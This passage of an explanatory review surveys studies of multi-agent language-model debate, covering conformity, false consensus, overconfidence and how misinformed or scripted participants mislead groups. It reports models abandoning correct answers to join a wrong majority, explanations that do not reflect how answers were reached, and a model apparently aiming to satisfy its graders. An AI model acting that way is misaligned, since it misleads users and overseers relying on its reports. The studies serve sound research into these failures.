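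Batra and colleagues also calculated the effective number of independent votes on questions that had initially divided the group. After twelve rounds of debate, three copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. A user who sees three copies agree after a long debate therefore learns hardly more than they would from one copy.

Some groups that first split two to one were unanimous after three rounds. These groups settled on the original majority's answer 73% of the time for Llama, 76% for Qwen and 83% for Gemma. The figure in the copying model is 73%, the same as for Llama. This doesn't prove that Llama's copies were copying at random, but their majority won no more often than it would have if they were.

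The loss of dissent is a practical problem when people use disagreement to decide what to check. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models, each from a different provider and including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, judge whether computer programs were correct. Running each program on a full set of tests established the true answer. The models first judged the programs separately. Each model then saw the other six verdicts in random order and without names, along with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each verdict.

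The table follows the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| | First answers | Round 1 of debate | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Votes split four to three | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts changed by the check | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the convergence happened in the first round of debate. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. At first the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. By the third round it was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them.

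The last row shows the effect of a checking vote. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result, trying each of the seven judges in turn. Before the debate, this changed the verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials, always from wrong to right. After one or more rounds of debate, it changed no verdicts. Replacing one vote can change a majority of seven only when the split is four to three, and such splits had nearly disappeared. The lost benefit was small, since the eight changes involved only two programs, but from round 2 on, even a perfect check would have made no difference if it counted as one vote.

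In this group, however, dissent before the debate was only a weak sign of error. The first verdict was wrong on 16 of 176 programs with a split vote (9%) and on 8 of 115 with a unanimous one (7%). Dissent was more informative among all 600 programs that Shu started with, where the majority was right 65.3% of the time after a four-to-three vote and 85.5% of the time otherwise. The 291 programs are easier than the full set because Shu dropped any program for which a judge's reply contained no readable verdict. Of the programs dropped in the first round of debate, 31.1% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7% of those kept. Most of the failures involved one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, and the other six judges converged just as quickly without it. But the experiment cannot show what debate does to many of the most disputed programs, where dissent would have been most useful.

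Shu found the same pattern in a smaller test on mathematics problems. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 73.8% to 97.2% of 141 solutions, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

### Reconsideration, conformity and persuasion

A record of a debate shows when a model changed its answer, but not whether it would have done so without the debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o, which answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth. On 1,040 of the disputed questions, each copy started from its first answer and answered again under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the other copies, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. This produced 5,200 copy-question pairs.

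When the copies reconsidered their answers without seeing the others' responses, they changed 37% of them, so counting every change after a debate as peer influence would greatly overstate that influence. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer when the copy could see the others' answers but not their reasons, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. Another 487 answers stayed the same in both tests but changed to another copy's answer when the reasoning was visible. These changes are the closest the study comes to isolating persuasion.

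| What made the answer change | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The others' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsideration had the best balance of corrections to new errors. Changes that needed the others' reasoning did slightly more harm than good, though the difference could be due to chance. These answers were also the most resistant to change, so the row doesn't show how useful reasoning is in general. A copy can also adopt a right answer only if another copy has given it, and for 49% of the copies that kept a wrong answer after reconsidering, no other copy had the right one. When Hao and colleagues adjusted for this and for how many others supported the copy's first answer, helpful adoptions were about 8 percentage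 points more common than harmful ones.

That advantage didn't make the group's verdict more accurate. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority verdict was right 76.22% of the time on the first answers, 77.35% after reconsideration alone, and the same 77.35% after the copies read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsideration alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority verdicts and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

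Shu's controls used a similar method on 280 programs, in this case measuring how many verdicts became unanimous.

| What each judge received before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First answers, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Nothing from the other judges | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
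| Their real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Most of the rise in unanimity came from asking the judges to take a second careful look, without any contact between them. Seeing each other's real verdicts added 6 points, and seeing the reasoning added another 4. When judges changed their minds after reading random verdicts unrelated to the program, they moved towards the majority they had been shown 89.5% of the time, compared with 96.3% with genuine peers. One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

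The two studies' results can be put on a similar scale, although one counts changed answers and the other measures the rise in unanimity.

| Share due to | Hao and colleagues | Shu |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 55% | 80% |
| Seeing the others' answers | 27% | 12% |
| Seeing their reasoning as well | 14% | 8% |

The remaining 4% in the first column are changes that fit none of these patterns. Both studies attribute changes to reconsideration first and only the remainder to the other causes. This may understate peer influence, because a model that would have switched on its own might also have switched under pressure. The last row may overstate persuasion, because adding the reasoning also makes the message longer and changes its format.

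In Batra and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reflection brought only about 36% of divided groups to agreement and debate brought nearly all of them, so most of the unanimity depended on contact. The difference probably comes partly from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Shu set it to zero, as did Hao and colleagues, but Batra and colleagues set it to 1.0, so copies answering alone kept varying. Models also differ widely in how readily they change their answers. When they reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its disputed answers on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Among Shu's judges, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing its peers' and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The relative contributions of the three causes will therefore vary between panels.

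Batra and colleagues also examined when a model decides to change its answer. They took cases in which a copy had changed its answer after reading the others, and made it answer before writing any reasoning. Qwen already gave its new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% of the cases in which it had changed its answer under reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. A model's written explanation for changing its answer therefore often doesn't describe how it reached the decision, and may mislead someone reading the debate to find out why a dissenter gave in.

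A model that decides early may still have been persuaded, since it has already read the others' arguments. When the researchers removed either the reasoning or the final answer from the messages, the reasoning alone moved Qwen's preference about twice as far as the answer alone. But reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious, so a model could conform to that conclusion even when the final answer is removed. The same text also had considerably more influence when it was labeled as the model's own earlier answer. A stated record of success on similar questions moved all three models more than a professor's title did. It is sensible to give weight to a good record, but doing so is different from being convinced by an argument.

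### When reading others makes answers worse

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used a further control to test whether the content of other models' reasoning helps. Ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics and science questions over three rounds. The copies debated in one condition, revised their answers alone in another, and received reasoning about unrelated problems in the third.

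Debate was less accurate than revising alone for all three models on both tests, although for Llama-3.1-8B the differences could be due to chance. On the science test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 60.7% of the time after debate, 66.7% after revising alone and 65.0% after reading unrelated reasoning. But its copies agreed more after debate. On average, 90.1% of them gave the most common answer, compared with 81.7% when they worked alone. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens.

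Qwen's copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, the study's highest figure for conformity. Some of them would have reached that answer on their own, so the difference in agreement between debating and working alone, about 8 points, better measures the effect of contact. Letting each copy read two others instead of nine lowered the adoption rate only to 77.2%.

Ministral-3-8B failed in a different way on the mathematics test. After reading the others' work, its copies abandoned 70% of their correct answers. They didn't converge on a common mistake; agreement fell from 55.2% when they worked alone to 42.3% in debate. Accuracy was 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after revising alone. At least one copy had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the vote usually chose another. Debate can therefore lower accuracy without producing false consensus, and the user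 can at least take the remaining disagreement as a warning. These are small models, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones, and Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two of the three on only 100 questions per subject.

### How a slight bias can become a consensus

The copying model has no preference between answers. If every member leans slightly towards one answer, discussion can turn the lean into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, described this with an equation that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. For a choice between two options, let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone chooses the first option to +1 when everyone chooses the second. Leaving out random variation, the balance in the next round is

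m(next) = tanh[(λz·m + h) / T]

Here z is the number of other models each model reads, λ is how strongly it conforms to them, h is its own bias, and T is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

The outcome depends mainly on λz/T, the pull of the group relative to the randomness of each answer. Suppose the bias is so slight that models answering alone would split 52.5% to 47.5%. If λz/T is 0.5, discussion widens the split only to about 55% to 45%. If it is 2, the split ends at about 98% to 2%. The shift from a small effect to near unanimity happens near 1, abruptly in very large groups but gradually in groups of the usual size.

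Okawa's experiments followed this pattern. In groups choosing between two meaningless symbols, or deciding whether to assign a task to "Jane" or "John", low temperatures turned weak leanings into almost complete agreement. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommending investments settled on American stocks within one or two rounds when the temperature was low. Models judging chatbot answers came to favour answers from their own model and agreed less with human judges. Mixing models weakened the effect. The final balance ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups of three different models, depending on how strongly Okawa biased the models towards one option.

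Low temperature would make copies with the same bias agree even if they never communicated, because each would nearly always give its preferred answer. Agreement at low temperature is therefore not enough to show conformity. The growth of the bias over the rounds is better evidence. However, Okawa's estimate of λ from the gender test was negative for the GPT models, which means they tended to move away from the others' choices. For those models, at least, a shared bias may explain more of the agreement than conformity does.

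De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, came to that conclusion more generally. He placed identical models on a square grid, where each saw its four neighbours' yes-or-no answers. In the models he studied, built-in bias had much more influence than the neighbours, and he found no genuine threshold. By contrast, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found strong conformity in most of nine models tested on about 100 pairs of opposing opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in a range where, according to the theory, a group could stay united behind the opinion its members would individually tend to reject. Individual bias couldn't produce such a consensus, because it favours the opposite opinion. Most of the tests in these three studies had no right answer, so they measure how groups come to agree, not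 how often they are wrong.

### Overturning a wrong majority

A vote cannot help when most reviewers are wrong, so debate could be worth using in those cases. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles in which every character is a knight (who tells the truth), a knave (who lies) or a spy (who may do either). Each model first assigned roles to all the characters. The models then discussed one character at a time, and each model could revise its answer after reading the others' responses.

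Debate raised the models' average accuracy from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on those with eight. The accuracy of the group's combined answers rose even more, from 17.3% to 69.3% on the four-character puzzles, though some of that gain may have come from letting a separate model, such as GPT-5, settle ties. Because Wu and colleagues compared the models with their own first attempts, some of the improvement may also come from going through the puzzle again step by step, which a model could do alone.

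Most discussions confirmed a majority that was already right, and models that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Models that started a round in a wrong majority recovered much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the mixed teams.

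These rare reversals had the strongest positive association with final accuracy of any change of position, and the association was stronger on larger puzzles. This is partly to be expected, since correcting a wrong majority can change the result, while confirming a right one leaves it unchanged. Debate can make a panel more accurate than a vote would by correcting a wrong majority, but if it only persuades dissenters to join the majority, it just makes the panel look more certain.

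A model is much more likely to accept the right answer when more of its peers have it. Hao and colleagues fixed the answers of four peers and found that GPT-4o answered correctly 5.6% of the time when none of them was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single correct peer therefore had some influence, but far less than a majority. Peers can also lead a model to a wrong answer, including one from a planted or misinformed participant.

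Logic puzzles also give a minority an unusually good chance of persuading the others, because anyone can check whether an assignment of roles contradicts a character's statement. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments. Models that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while those that didn't were generally right less than 55% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 may have rated some arguments highly because their conclusions were correct, which would exaggerate the difference. For the child's prescription, a dissenting reviewer would likewise have the best chance with an argument the others can verify, such as multiplying the child's weight by the recommended dose per kilogram.

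## How a confidently wrong participant moves the group

One reviewer with a wrong answer can win over others who started with the right one. In the usual explanation, the mistaken reviewer states its answer firmly, the others take the firmness as a sign of knowledge, and one who was right but unsure switches. The rest then see two reviewers behind the wrong answer, even though the second has no new evidence beyond the first one's confidence.

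Suppose three reviewers work out a child's dose from a badly written note. Two correctly get 40 mg, each with 45% confidence. The third misplaces the decimal point and gets 400 mg, with 95% confidence. An ordinary vote gives 40 mg. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer, so 400 mg wins by 0.95 to 0.90. If one of the first two reviewers then switches to 400 mg with 90% confidence, the totals become 1.85 for 400 mg and 0.45 for 40 mg.

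Weighting answers by confidence is sensible if the stated confidence is accurate. Suppose four doses are equally likely beforehand, the reviewers' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong doses, and each reviewer is right as often as its confidence implies. Someone who saw only the three answers should put the probability of 400 mg at 88% and of 40 mg at 9%. But if the confident reviewer is right only 60% of the time when it claims 95%, 40 mg becomes more likely, at 48% compared with 36% for 400 mg. This reversal happens when the reviewer's real accuracy falls below about 67%.

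### How well stated confidence tracks the truth

Language models tend to state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's average confidence in its first answers was 99.5% when it was right and 97.2% when it was wrong. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that answers given with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. A reviewer who is right about 58% of the time would fall short of the 67% needed in the dose example. After a round of debate, the models' confidence correlated at 0.69 with their earlier confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right.

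Discussion can make confidence an even weaker sign that an answer is right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Final confidence was still higher for right answers, but the gap had narrowed by about 5 points, and final confidence in wrong answers was near 90%.

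In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued assigned sides in 60 policy debates and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Only one side can win, so the estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. When models debated identical copies of themselves, confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. However, arguing an assigned side encourages optimism, and human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average. The study also measured confidence in winning a debate, not confidence in a false fact.

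AI judges can become less confident after seeing both sides of a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their average confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points after the debate in all seven multi-judge set-ups. But their confidence still reflected the belief the researchers had given them in a prompt more than whether an answer was correct. They were 10.0 points more confident in answers that fitted that belief, and only 3.5 points more confident in correct ones.

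### One misinformed participant

A participant that has read something false can unintentionally mislead a group. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of a debate a short passage that supported a wrong answer, presenting it as extra information. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on common-sense puzzles, moral judgements and factual questions. When a model answered alone, a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and filler text of the same length rarely changed accuracy by more than 6 points.

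In the main experiment, three copies of a model debated for up to five turns, and one, two or all three had read the false passage. Becker and colleagues compared the result with a majority vote among three copies that had read the same passages but never communicated. Without this comparison, debate looks robust to one misinformed member because the other two usually determine the outcome, which is also true of a vote.

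With one misinformed copy, debate was never significantly better than the matched vote, and on the moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. In the vote, the other two copies outnumbered the misinformed one, but in the debate it could persuade them. With two or three misinformed copies, debate did better than the vote by up to 24 points. GLM and GPT-OSS gained on every task, but Llama gained nothing on the common-sense puzzles. Still, debates in which all three copies had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single copy that had not read it.

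The misinformed copy influenced its peers mainly because it disagreed with them so often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for a copy that had read nothing. When two copies disagreed, peers adopted the misinformed copy's answer no more often than any other dissenter's. For example, if peers accept a fifth of dissenting answers, a copy that dissents 80% of the time changes their answer 16% of the time, while one that dissents 20% of the time does so only 4% of the time. This comparison of adoption rates slightly understates the misinformed copy's persuasiveness, because the other dissenters usually had the right answer.

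Peers who disagreed with the misinformed copy also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). Part of this difference may come from how the study counted adoptions. Peers who speak after the misinformed copy can already have read its answer before they disagree with it, so they have rejected it once. Those who speak earlier haven't seen its answer yet, and some accept it when they do. Under one of the two decision rules, the last speaker's final answer became the group's, so speaking last also let the misinformed copy decide the group's answer directly.

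A lone participant with good information can influence the group more than one with bad information. On the common-sense puzzles, giving one copy a passage that supported the right answer produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Misinforming one copy produced 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where GLM showed no difference.

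*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared unanimous and mixed groups of peers across four models and seven datasets, and its result for unanimous peers was less encouraging. Unanimously wrong peers were much more effective at leading models away from right answers than unanimously right peers were at leading them away from wrong ones. This is compatible with the result from Becker and colleagues, who tested one informed copy with a passage it could use as evidence rather than a unanimous group.

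The false passages in these debates were unusually effective because Becker and colleagues used only those that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage as the excluded ones. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting when all three copies had read it.

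### Weaker models in a stronger group

A participant may also be wrong because it is less capable. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in groups of three. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. The table shows how much two rounds of debate changed the accuracy of the majority answer, in percentage points.

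| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Replacing one Llama with a Mistral roughly doubled the accuracy lost to debate on all three tests. The same replacement in a GPT group lowered accuracy by a few points at most, which could be chance with 100 questions per test and five repetitions. Differences in ability do not always hurt, since the group with one model of each kind improved on two tests. A group of three Llamas also lost accuracy, so debate can do harm even without a weaker member.

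Models in these debates changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. That count alone is weak evidence, because a model that starts out right on 80% of questions has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Better evidence is that a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group had given it, and less likely with each peer who agreed. When Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, switches from right to wrong did not decrease, and in many cases they increased.

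### Groups that share a false memory

The later steps of the explanation, in which several participants come to support the same error, are easier to study with a scripted group. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first alone, then again after a conversation in which the other participants supported a plausible wrong answer. They called the result a Mandela effect, after the common false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

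In one version, the others agreed and offered false evidence. In another, they played roles that resemble the steps of a real cascade. One stated the wrong answer, another invented supporting details, a third claimed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and the last expressed doubt and then gave in. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% when it answered alone to 36.0% after simple agreement and 41.6% after the role-play. Qwen3-235B's rose from 25.5% to 68.9% and 74.8%. The role-play overturned more correct answers than simple agreement in nine of the 13 models.

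Most of the effect came from the first wrong participant. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one wrong participant overturned about 37% of correct answers in the simple version, and seven overturned about 56%. Each member who switches to the wrong answer therefore adds to the pressure on the rest, but less than the first wrong participant did. In the role-play, influence peaked with six participants. With nine or more, models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large, coordinated group looked suspicious.

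The error persisted after the conversation more in some models than in others. Xu and colleagues had each model summarise the discussion and later answer from the summary. After the simple version, the share of correct answers overturned fell from 27.4% to 3.0% for GPT-5, but only from 53.3% to 49.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A system that passes summaries between sessions could therefore preserve an error after the participant who introduced it has left.

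### Whether confidence is the cause

None of these experiments isolates confidence. A misinformed participant has a false passage to cite, a weak model reasons badly, and a scripted group supplies invented evidence. To show that confidence itself persuades, a study has to vary only how firmly a participant states the same message.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a situation close to this. One copy of a model neutrally explained the right answer to a question, and another argued forcefully and emotionally for a false one. A third copy, acting as judge, chose between them and rated its confidence. For instance, when the question was whether sharks can get cancer, the persuasive copy replied, "Absolutely not. Sharks possess a unique immune system." Judges from five open models sometimes chose the false answer, often with high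 confidence.

Agarwal and Khanna weighted each decision by the judge's confidence, so confident errors count for more. A judge that picks the falsehood on two questions out of ten is wrong 20% of the time. If its confidence is 0.9 on those two and 0.5 on the other eight, its weighted error rate is 1.8 / 5.8, or 31%.

The experiment randomized the order of the two answers and gave both the same word limit, which rules out simple effects of position and length. But the forceful answer was always the false one, and it differed from the true answer in emotion and argument as well as confidence. The false answers also came from a test built on common misconceptions, so a judge may have already believed some of them. The experiment did not test how a judge responds to the same falsehood stated calmly.

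*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of wording more cleanly by keeping each answer's content and adding a phrase such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but". AI judges marked the answers against a reference. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers with no added phrase, 90.1% with a confident phrase and 47.8% with a hedge. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. The smaller judge also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, so it was reacting to the wording, not the content. Human judges did not show this bias.

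Confident wording therefore did no better with the judges than a plain statement, but expressing doubt did worse. In the dose example, the reviewer with 400 mg may win more because the other two admit they are unsure than because it sounds confident. However, these judges had a reference answer to check against, and a debater without one might give confidence more weight.

Style also mattered little in the experiments with false passages. Becker and colleagues rewrote each false fact in eight styles, including rumour, propaganda and conspiracy theory. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third. This makes it doubtful that forceful language misled Agarwal and Khanna's judges, although a passage is not quite the same as another participant's opinion. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), however,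 found that argumentative style affected the final decision and that longer misleading arguments did more harm. But longer arguments usually contain more claims, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate.

A peer's claimed knowledge can make the same answer more persuasive. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested this by varying the speaker instead of the wording. The peer always proposed the option that the model considered second most likely. Models changed their answers 51% of the time when the prompt gave the peer a graduate degree and 46% when it gave a high-school diploma. Expertise in the question's subject made more difference on the GPQA science questions, where models changed their answers 72% of the time for an expert in the field and 46% for an expert in another.

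Cho and colleagues also report that models switched most when they had little confidence in their own answer and high "perceived confidence" in the peer. Despite its name, perceived confidence is the probability that the model itself gave to the peer's option before the peer spoke. A wrong answer therefore spreads more easily when the other models already find it plausible. Models switched to their own second choice 48% of the time and to the option they thought least likely 29% of the time.

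Much of what looks like deference to a confident colleague may be a reaction to seeing an answer in the prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer with no speaker attached moved a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the same answer from one named speaker. The rates were 74.7% with six repetitions and 62.7% with six speakers. Even when models had put more than 99% probability on a right answer, the text alone moved them 52% to 70% of the time.

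The same study supports the last step of the explanation. After switching from the right answer to a wrong one, the model gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, about as much as it had given the right answer before. The model is then as confident as the participant that misled it, so a later reader cannot tell from their confidence which of them worked the answer out.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a model received a message from another model before giving its final answer. In 77 of the 82 cases checked where a right answer became wrong, the model had switched to the exact wrong answer in the message. Replacing a message's correct conclusion with a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 comparisons, and correcting a wrong conclusion restored it in all 11. A message's conclusion seems to influence the model's answer regardless of the message's tone.

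*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether models would adopt a wrong answer presented without any supporting argument. Models had to trace an identification number through three linked facts in a log, and every prompt included a wrong number as a preliminary guess. When the background text was about software, GPT-5.4 was right every time, but its accuracy fell to 23% when the prompt added that two named AI auditors had agreed on the wrong number. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was at least 59% in every test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong number. The prompt also said that the auditors would evaluate the model's output, so GPT-5.4 may have been trying to satisfy its graders rather than deferring to better-informed colleagues.

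Overall, confidence mattered less in the controlled tests than the usual explanation implies. Participants who hedge lose support and those who claim expertise gain some, but a wrong answer stated on its own can be enough to move the group.

### The order of speaking

Studies have found that order can matter, but they differ on which position has the most influence. The misinformed copy in Becker and colleagues' debates did best when it spoke last. In Shehata and Li's experiment, swapping the names of the two auditors raised accuracy from 37% to 61% in one case, and the effect depended on which model the prompt named first. Cho and colleagues found that models changed their answers more when they read peers who disagreed with them before peers who agreed.

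These studies measure different things. A late speaker can benefit because its answer is recent or because nobody has yet had a chance to reject it, while a name at the head of a list can influence how a model reads the rest. The effect of order may also be small in ordinary debates. *More Debate, Same Evidence* compared speaking order with anonymity and temperature. Order made the most difference of the three, but its effect was small on five datasets. On one of them, letting participants see the full history of earlier rounds mattered more, raising accuracy from 78.8% to 83.6%.

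### When confidence helps

A confidently wrong participant does not always prevail. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. In 577 cases, the first speaker was wrong with more than 90% confidence and its partner corrected it. Confidence generally rose after these debates too, and a model that had changed its answer usually became considerably more confident. Rising confidence therefore does not by itself show that the group has gone wrong.

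Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that debate fails partly because participants do not share reliable information about how sure they are. They start from Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which debate leaves the expected chance of a right answer unchanged, but give more confident answers more weight. They prove that if right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected chance rises from round to round.

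In the earlier example, three participants start with weights that favour the right answer by 3 to 2, a 60% chance of being right. If each right answer adds 0.8 to the weight for that answer and each wrong one adds 0.5, the expected chance of a right answer after one round is 62.8%. If the wrong answers are the confident ones and the figures are swapped, it falls to 57.2%. The theorem therefore helps only a group whose members are already more confident when they are right.

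Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to meet that condition. During training, high confidence increased a model's reward for a right answer and its penalty for a wrong one. The model also earned a reward for reaching the right answer after reading the others' answers and confidence scores. Across six tests, debate among five trained copies was on average 5.2 points more accurate than ordinary debate for Qwen and 4.2 points more accurate for Llama. It beat a plain majority vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama.

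Some of that gain could come from practice at choosing between answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained other copies to choose without the reward for accurate confidence. When both kinds of copy started from a deliberately varied set of first answers, the copies trained on confidence scored 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 0.9 points higher for Llama. Accurate confidence therefore seems to help a little.

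The improvement also appeared on two tests that the training had not covered. But Zhu and colleagues did not include a participant that had read something false. Such a participant may state its confidence honestly and still be wrong, because its confidence reflects how well the answer fits what it has read.

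## How people respond when AI reviewers agree

A pharmacist who sees that three AI models have approved a prescription has to decide how much to trust their agreement, usually without knowing how much the models have in common. Experiments on human judgement suggest that many people would treat the approvals as three independent opinions even if they knew the models were similar.

### Counting the same evidence twice

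In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate a number accurately. Four computers each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw these four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and the average of that estimate with each of the other three. Participants knew how the numbers were produced, and had to pass a quiz on calculating such numbers before starting.

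In one round, the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The second group therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone can recover the 9 by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12. The best estimate for both groups was the average of the four original numbers, 7.75. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Averaging the numbers the second group saw gives 9.88, because it gives the first computer's estimate a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter. In this round, this mistake happened to bring people closer to the truth, but in general it moves answers too far towards the first computer's estimate.

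The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 means removing the overlap completely and 1 means ignoring it, an error called correlation neglect. Seeing overlapping numbers raised the average score by 0.38. Most participants scored near 0 or 1, so the average describes few of them. Tripling the payment made participants take longer but didn't reduce the error.

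Simplifying the task to two computers and a single average eliminated the error. It came back when participants saw more messages based on the same two estimates, although the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, participants switched between overlapping and separate estimates, and the instructions told them to pay attention to which they were getting. This lowered the score by 0.25. Participants could evidently do the calculation, but many didn't notice that they needed to.

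A user of several AI models has a harder problem, because nobody can say exactly what the models share, so the user cannot subtract it. Adding models may also make the overlap easier to miss, as adding messages did in the experiment. In more recent experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, cited by Sasahara and colleagues, individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

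### Why a sound panel can look divided

People may also read too much into disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues define "visible dissent" as a vote with at least two advisers on each side. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, its probability is

1 − pᴷ − Kpᴷ⁻¹q − qᴷ − Kqᴷ⁻¹p

The four subtracted terms are the probabilities that everyone is right, that all but one are right, that everyone is wrong, and that all but one are wrong. Each shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so visible dissent becomes nearly certain. A correct majority also becomes nearly certain, but at a different rate.

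In a large panel of K advisers, each with accuracy p and error rate q, the probability of no visible dissent shrinks roughly as pᴷ, and the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(pq))ᴷ. The two rates are equal when p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 80%. Below that accuracy, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, while at 80% or above it never does. The change happens at 32 advisers if each is right 75% of the time, at 14 for 70%, and at 6 for 60%.

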